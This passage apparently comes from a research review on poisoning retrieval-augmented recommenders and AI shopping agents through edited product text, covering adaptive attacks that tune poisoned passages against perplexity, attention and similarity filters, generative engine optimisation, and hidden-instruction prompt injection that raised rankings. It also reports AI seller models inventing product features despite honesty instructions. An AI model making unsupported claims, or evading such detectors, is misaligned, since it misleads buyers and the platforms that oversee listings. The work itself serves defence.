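A detection rate measured on old attacks may fall sharply once attackers know about the detector. *RAGSentinel* (2026) argues that poisoned documents already look relevant, fluent and plausible, so a defence that uses only surface features of the text relies on what the attacker controls. Tests of adaptive attacks vary greatly in how hard the attacker tries.

Cheng and colleagues call two of their attacks adaptive. In one, GPT-4 rewrote the poisoned texts, and in the other, people rewrote them by hand to resemble honest documents. RAGuard caught at least 92% of the first kind and 98% of the second. Neither attack involved scoring drafts on perplexity or similarity to the question and revising them until they passed. RAGuard computes perplexity with GPT-2, which anyone can download, so an attacker could do this.

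Choudhary and colleagues optimised attacks against their own filter. Their software repeatedly changed a poisoned passage to spread the model's attention more evenly while keeping the wrong answer. These attacks succeeded 22% of the time on average. The highest rate, 35%, occurred both on Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, where the ordinary version of the attack had succeeded against the filter 4% of the time, and on multiple-choice news questions with Llama 2, where it had succeeded 13% of the time. The comparison is uneven, because each test of the optimised attacks used just 20 questions (so 35% is seven questions), chosen with a preference for those on which earlier attacks had worked.

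The attack software in these tests also needed the model's internal values and the exact text of the other nine passages, and each question took between 1.7 and 5.2 hours of computing on average. Few attackers could do this at scale today. The experiment still shows that an attacker who targets a filter directly can get a very different result from one who only rephrases the text.

Changes to the retrieval system can also give a false sense of security. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* reports that adding a re-ranking step greatly weakens earlier attacks, but an attack designed for that step can work with a single inserted document. Other filters have not been tested even against a variety of ordinary attacks. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) proposes two filters and reports strong results against PoisonedRAG, but lists other kinds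 of attack as untested, including emotional attacks, which sound closest to the praise and criticism that the Bari group added to film descriptions.

A seller could adapt to a similarity threshold much more easily than to an attention filter. The reference text is usually on the public product page, and many encoders are free to download. A seller who knows or guesses the encoder can score hundreds of drafts a second on an ordinary computer and submit only one that passes. If the platform keeps its encoder secret, the seller can test drafts on a few popular encoders and choose one that passes by a margin. PUDA, the attack that combined rewritten titles with fake accounts, already searched for titles in roughly this way.

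## Live marketplaces: ordinary edits, seller optimisation and edit records

A seller who tests drafts in private submits only the finished text, which arrives at the marketplace alongside other sellers' edits. How well a check works depends on what those other edits look like, and there is little public data on them.

### What public data shows about ordinary edits

Researchers mostly work with snapshots of listings. *How Prolific Sellers Self-Present* (2026) analyses 1.6 million live listings from Reverb, a marketplace for musical instruments. The researchers collected each description along with its price, page views and age, but no earlier versions, so the data can't show how often sellers changed their text. *E-GEO* takes its products from a release of about 23 million Amazon listings, also a snapshot. Neither dataset contains the honest edits that a platform needs to calibrate a similarity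 threshold.

The median description in the Reverb data is 137 words, which would usually fit within the default input limit of all-MiniLM-L6-v2. But the average is 202 words and the longest description has 11,460, so many listings would exceed the limit.

Platforms publish some of their procedures, such as Amazon's 14-day review window and OpenAI's daily product feed. These don't measure how often sellers change their descriptions, because a seller can upload the same description every day for a year.

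### The Bountiful case

Regulators also limit what sellers can do to a product page. In February 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused supplement maker The Bountiful Company of deceiving Amazon shoppers. The case concerned a tool for linking very similar products as variations of each other. Davis+Gilbert's *FTC Orders The Bountiful Company to Pay $600,000 in Fines* (2023), a law firm's summary, explains that linked products share one page, which shows their combined number of ratings, their average stars and any badge that one of them has earned.

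According to the FTC, Bountiful linked new supplements to established ones to make the new ones look popular. The case was the agency's first against "review hijacking". The settlement required Bountiful to pay $600,000 and barred it from creating variations that distort what consumers think of its products. The company maintained that its practices had neither deceived nor harmed consumers, according to Fox Business' *FTC alleges supplement company ‘Hijacked’ Amazon reviews to boost sales*.

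The alleged deception was in the links between products. Every description could have stayed the same, and its similarity to the reference text would then have been exactly 1. The FTC's complaint was also about misleading people, not a language model.

AI shoppers respond to the same signals, though. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* randomly assigned badges and varied ratings in a mock shop. For a product that an AI agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the chance to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. An extra 0.1 stars raised it to between 15% and 20%. A seller who gained a badge or a better rating by linking products could therefore mislead an AI shopper without changing the item text.

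Neither Bountiful nor the attack experiments on films and products are confirmed cases of poisoned item text in a deployed retrieval-augmented recommender. Researchers ran the experiments on their own test systems. To confirm a real case, an investigator would need the earlier text, the recommendations before and after the edit, and evidence of why the seller made the edit. Outsiders rarely have all of this, so a lack of public cases would be weak evidence of how common the practice is. A regulator can get more of this evidence. For example, the FTC had obtained internal messages about what Bountiful officials knew, according to The Washington Times (2023).

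### Rewriting product text for AI shoppers

Many sellers have an open reason to write for AI systems. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, or GEO.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* measured the effect of one rewrite per product. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was not statistically significant in three quarters of the category-buyer combinations. The large gains the study lists for the rest range from 9.0 to 23.6 points.

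One of those gains was a 21.8-point rise in a desk mat's share with GPT-4.1 as the buyer. The old title had 30 words, five of them "desk". The new one has 19 and moves the material, "non-slip" and "waterproof" towards the front. An edit budget of 10% would reject this rewrite, because shortening the title alone took 11 deletions. A similarity threshold of 0.80 would probably accept it, since the only new word is "large". With Gemini as the buyer, the same title gained just 2.0 points, which could be chance.

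The gains in *E-GEO* are modest too. *E-GEO* rewrote one of ten Amazon listings without using the shopper's request and measured how far the listing moved in a language model's ranking. Asking for an advertising style lowered listings by 1.2 to 2.3 places on average, which fits the poor results of appended praise in the attacks on RecFormer. Software then improved 15 rewriting instructions by trial and error. The improved versions mostly asked for a short summary, clear headings, the words shoppers search for, and no unsupported claims. None raised listings by more than 0.67 places on average with any of the five ranking models.

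*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) moved the test to public web pages. The researchers invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product, all with the same specifications. One version kept the original text, and five optimisation methods rewrote the others. They gave ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini links to the six pages and asked for a ranking. Claude received the text directly, without web access.

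The table shows how often each version came first. By chance, each would come first 17% of the time. The last column gives the number of descriptions that an automatic check flagged for containing numbers the specifications did not support.

| Version | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini | Claude | Flagged for numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 44.9% | not checked |
| CORE | 76.3% | 67.5% | 66.3% | 2.6% | 1 of 80 |
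| Statistics Addition | 10.0% | 11.3% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 80 of 80 |
| E-GEO's method | 5.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 41.0% | 2 of 80 |
| AgenticGEO | 3.8% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 2.6% | 3 of 80 |
| C-SEO | 2.5% | 8.8% | 2.5% | 7.7% | 0 of 80 |

CORE revises its text in response to rankings and, unlike the other methods, had received rankings from ChatGPT itself before the test. All five methods also rewrote the seven customer reviews on each page, so the gains don't come from item text alone.

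The size of CORE's lead is uncertain. With equal prices and links in random order, Gemini put CORE first for 82.5% of brands. With links in two fixed orders, each the reverse of the other, it did so for only 23.8% and 28.8%. Link order alone does not easily explain why both figures were so much lower. Still, the original had the worst average rank of the six versions in every run on ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. Kong and colleagues generated the originals from templates, so a seller who already writes well would probably gain less.

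### Did the rewrites stay truthful?

In Kong and colleagues' test, CORE came first far more often than Statistics Addition, even though Statistics Addition's instructions allow hypothetical data and it invented figures such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". But the automatic check covered only numbers in descriptions, so CORE's text could contain other false claims.

In *E-GEO*, three volunteers compared 100 rewritten descriptions with the originals and scored their truthfulness from 0 (completely fabricated) to 100 (completely faithful). The average was 91.1, and no rating was below 77. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the rewrites added ordinary marketing language, such as calling a flip-flop comfortable and stylish. All 100 came from one rewriting model and one improved instruction, which changed rankings by between −0.08 and +0.50 places on average. The ratings therefore don't cover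 the rewrites by GPT-5 and Claude, which gained the most with a simple instruction.

Small additions can matter to a buyer. *E-GEO* prints a rewritten description of shoe insoles. The original says they absorb shock and provide cushioning, while the new version says they minimise impact on the "feet, knees, and lower back", which sounds more like a health claim.

Models told to be truthful can still make unsupported claims. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* instructed its seller model not to make up features, but the model recommended calling the desk mat "large" with the caveat "if true", then put the word in the title. *Toolflation* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI merchants told to beat a rival claimed features their product lacked, even when also told to be honest. *Toolflation* itself studies AI agents that sell data tools, and checks each claim against both the evidence the seller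 had and what the tool actually returns. The two checks can disagree, because a seller may make a claim without evidence that turns out to be correct.

Openly manipulative text was easier for AI systems to recognise. *E-GEO* asked its five ranking models to list questionable products and move them down. They flagged every listing rewritten with extreme superlatives and guarantees, and lowered them by 2.3 to 4.2 places on average. Hidden instructions, a form of prompt injection, were more effective against two of the models. Llama 4 Maverick flagged 21% of them and raised the listings by 3.4 places, while DeepSeek V3.2 flagged 77% and still raised the listings by 2.5.

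The researchers also had software revise the instructions for the superlative style so that the texts would gain rank without being flagged. The flag rate fell from 100% to under 8% with every model, and the average change in rank became slightly positive. The revised instructions for this and two other starting styles had moved towards careful, factual prose. *E-GEO* concludes that the ranking models reward better content rather than manipulation. That may be so for these texts, but a low flag rate does not show that their claims are true.

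### Where optimisation becomes poisoning

Researchers disagree about which rewrites a detector should catch. *GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) sets out to detect optimisation, and labels a web page as optimised if someone has altered it to make AI search systems choose it more often, whether or not its claims are true.

Their detector takes only the finished page as input, but they trained it on pairs of texts. It learned to raise its score after an optimising rewrite and leave the score unchanged after a language model had only polished the grammar and phrasing. This is one of the few tests to include honest edits. The training raised F1, a combined measure of detection rate and precision where 1 is perfect, from 0.862 to 0.944. Flagging every text would have given an F1 of 0.770.

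The false-positive rate still differed by 10.8 percentage points between honest pages written by people and those written by AI, so it was at least 10.8% for one group. When Chu and colleagues ran their pipeline on 10,095 pages from real search results, it flagged 8.9%. Much of that total could be false alarms if the detector's error rate was similar there. The flagged share rose from 7.0% of pages last modified in 2024 to 16.4% of those last modified in 2026, but an increase in AI writing could explain part of the rise. Chu and colleagues call these figures estimates because nobody knows which live pages were optimised. They also sampled general web pages, not marketplace listings.

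*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulates a market and defines fabrication as advertising an attribute that the product does not have. A merchant who adds a true attribute is not fabricating, even if the merchant had not been shown that attribute. The simulator has a record of every product's real attributes, which a marketplace often lacks.

A marketplace could also judge rewrites by their effect on users. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) scores rewrites on both visibility and the usefulness of the search engine. On this view, a seller may optimise freely as long as the answers remain useful.

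These definitions classify the desk mat's new title differently. Chu and colleagues' definition would count it as optimised, because the seller model wrote it to persuade an AI buyer. Under the invention test, the result depends on whether 23.6 by 13.7 inches counts as "large", a fair description of a mouse mat but a doubtful one of a desk mat. Judged by usefulness, the title may be an improvement because it is shorter and clearer. A platform has to choose a definition before it can label examples or measure a detector's errors.

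A sudden change in sales doesn't reliably show that a listing was poisoned either. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, the researchers replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release and left the listings unchanged. Two products' shares fell by about 25 percentage points, and other products gained. A platform that treated every sudden gain as a sign of poisoning would have wrongly flagged sellers whose listings had not changed.

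### What an edit record proves

A platform can record how changes to an item's text came about instead of guessing the seller's purpose from the text. Each kind of record helps answer a different question.

| Record or check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Which words changed, and when | Whether the new words are true |
| Authenticated editor | Which account made the edit | Whether someone had stolen the password, and whether the owner is honest |
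| Signed change | That the holder of a certain key approved this exact text | Whether someone had stolen the key, and whether the text is true |
| Review queue | That a reviewer approved the edit | Whether the reviewer could check the facts |
| Manufacturer data | Whether the text agrees with the specification | Whether the specification is right, and any claim it doesn't cover |

The other measures depend on a version history. Staff can use it to restore an earlier text and to find a long series of small edits that each passed a similarity check. Requiring sellers to log in adds a name to each version, which helps when a competitor has changed a shared page.

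Sellers can also sign their changes. The seller's software computes a code, called a digital signature, from the text and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the text is exactly what the key holder signed. This check would reveal an alteration made by a data supplier between the seller and the recommender. It would also fail whenever the marketplace shortened a title, so the marketplace would have to sign its own version and keep the seller's signed version.

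None of these records shows that an authorised seller was honest. A perfect log of the Bountiful pages would have recorded a legitimate account using a tool that Amazon provided. The records are most useful against intruders and unauthorised editors. Comparing text alone is a poor way to detect them, because someone using a stolen account can make small edits too.

Comparison with a specification is the only check in the table that directly tests whether a description is true. Kong and colleagues built such a check into their product site. It is designed to flag a description if a number contradicts the specification or has no support in it, but to accept unit conversions and values that follow from the specification. It should catch the change from 12 hours to 24 in the water bottle's description.

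In a separate test on 194 numerical claims, the checking model missed 13 errors and raised five false alarms. It matched the majority verdict of three human reviewers on all 50 descriptions sampled from the site. That was an easy test, because all ten descriptions that the majority flagged came from the method that adds statistics. Kong and colleagues excluded a fourth reviewer after the fact. This raised the measured agreement between reviewers from 0.53 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect, but changed none of the majority verdicts.

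Their site also combines several checks. Contributors can change the descriptions and the reviews' titles and text, but not the specifications. Software rejects files with links, scripts or hidden characters, a model screens the rest for malicious content, and then a person reviews them. The site publishes accepted text in frozen versions with an identifier and a date, so anyone can trace a ranking to the exact text it was based on. Contributors don't need an account. They receive a token for later updates, which shows that an update came from the token's holder but doesn't identify the holder.

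Comparison with outside data is most useful when a listing contradicts itself. One Amazon speaker listing in *E-GEO* has "Bluetooth 3.0" in its title and "Bluetooth v4.0" in its description. The rewrite kept only 4.0, and checking whether that was right requires an outside source.

### Wikipedia's edit scores

Wikipedia is the best-documented example of software used to assess edits on a large live site. Its articles have public version histories, and volunteers can revert (undo) bad edits. Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023) built a model that covers 47 languages and report in *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* that it outperformed ORES, the scoring system then in use.

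Wikipedia uses such scores to help people find edits worth checking. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* describes extending the Revert Risk model to more language editions, so that a dashboard can show moderators recent edits filtered by score. A marketplace could use a similarity score the same way and leave the decision to a reviewer.

Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues (2019) report performance figures for their vandalism detector on Wikidata, a sister project that stores facts in structured fields, much like a product specification. The detector's ROC AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen bad edit than to a randomly chosen good one, was 0.963. Its PR AUC, roughly the share of flags that are correct, averaged over all detection rates, was 0.316. The PR AUC is much lower because good edits far outnumber vandalism, and GuardAgent would face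 the same base-rate problem.

Testing on balanced data hides this problem. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Develop a ML-based service to detect vandalism on Wikidata* reports that an early model was about 72% accurate on balanced data, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

Information about the editor can help a detector but also make it unfair. Heindorf and colleagues found that existing detectors gave much higher vandalism scores to good edits by new and anonymous users than to those by established users, which drove newcomers away. Their own detector reduced their measure of this bias from 310.7 to 11.9. A marketplace that judged edits partly by account age could be unfair to honest new sellers in the same way.

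Outsiders would also find a marketplace's system harder to examine than Wikipedia's, because a marketplace's records are usually private while Wikipedia's edit history is public. Even with that public history, *ORES-Inspect* (Levonian, Halfaker and Terveen, 2024) explains that auditing Wikipedia's models is difficult because the people involved have different priorities and the evidence is technically complex.

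The comparison with Wikipedia is also limited because sellers' descriptions have no community of editors to correct them. Wikipedia's models can learn from reverts, although editors revert changes for many reasons besides vandalism. A buyer who finds that the bottle keeps drinks cold for 12 hours instead of 24 can return it or complain, but usually can't restore the old text. A marketplace could train a detector on returns and complaints instead, but these arrive only after the sale, and many buyers will never check how long the bottle keeps drinks cold.
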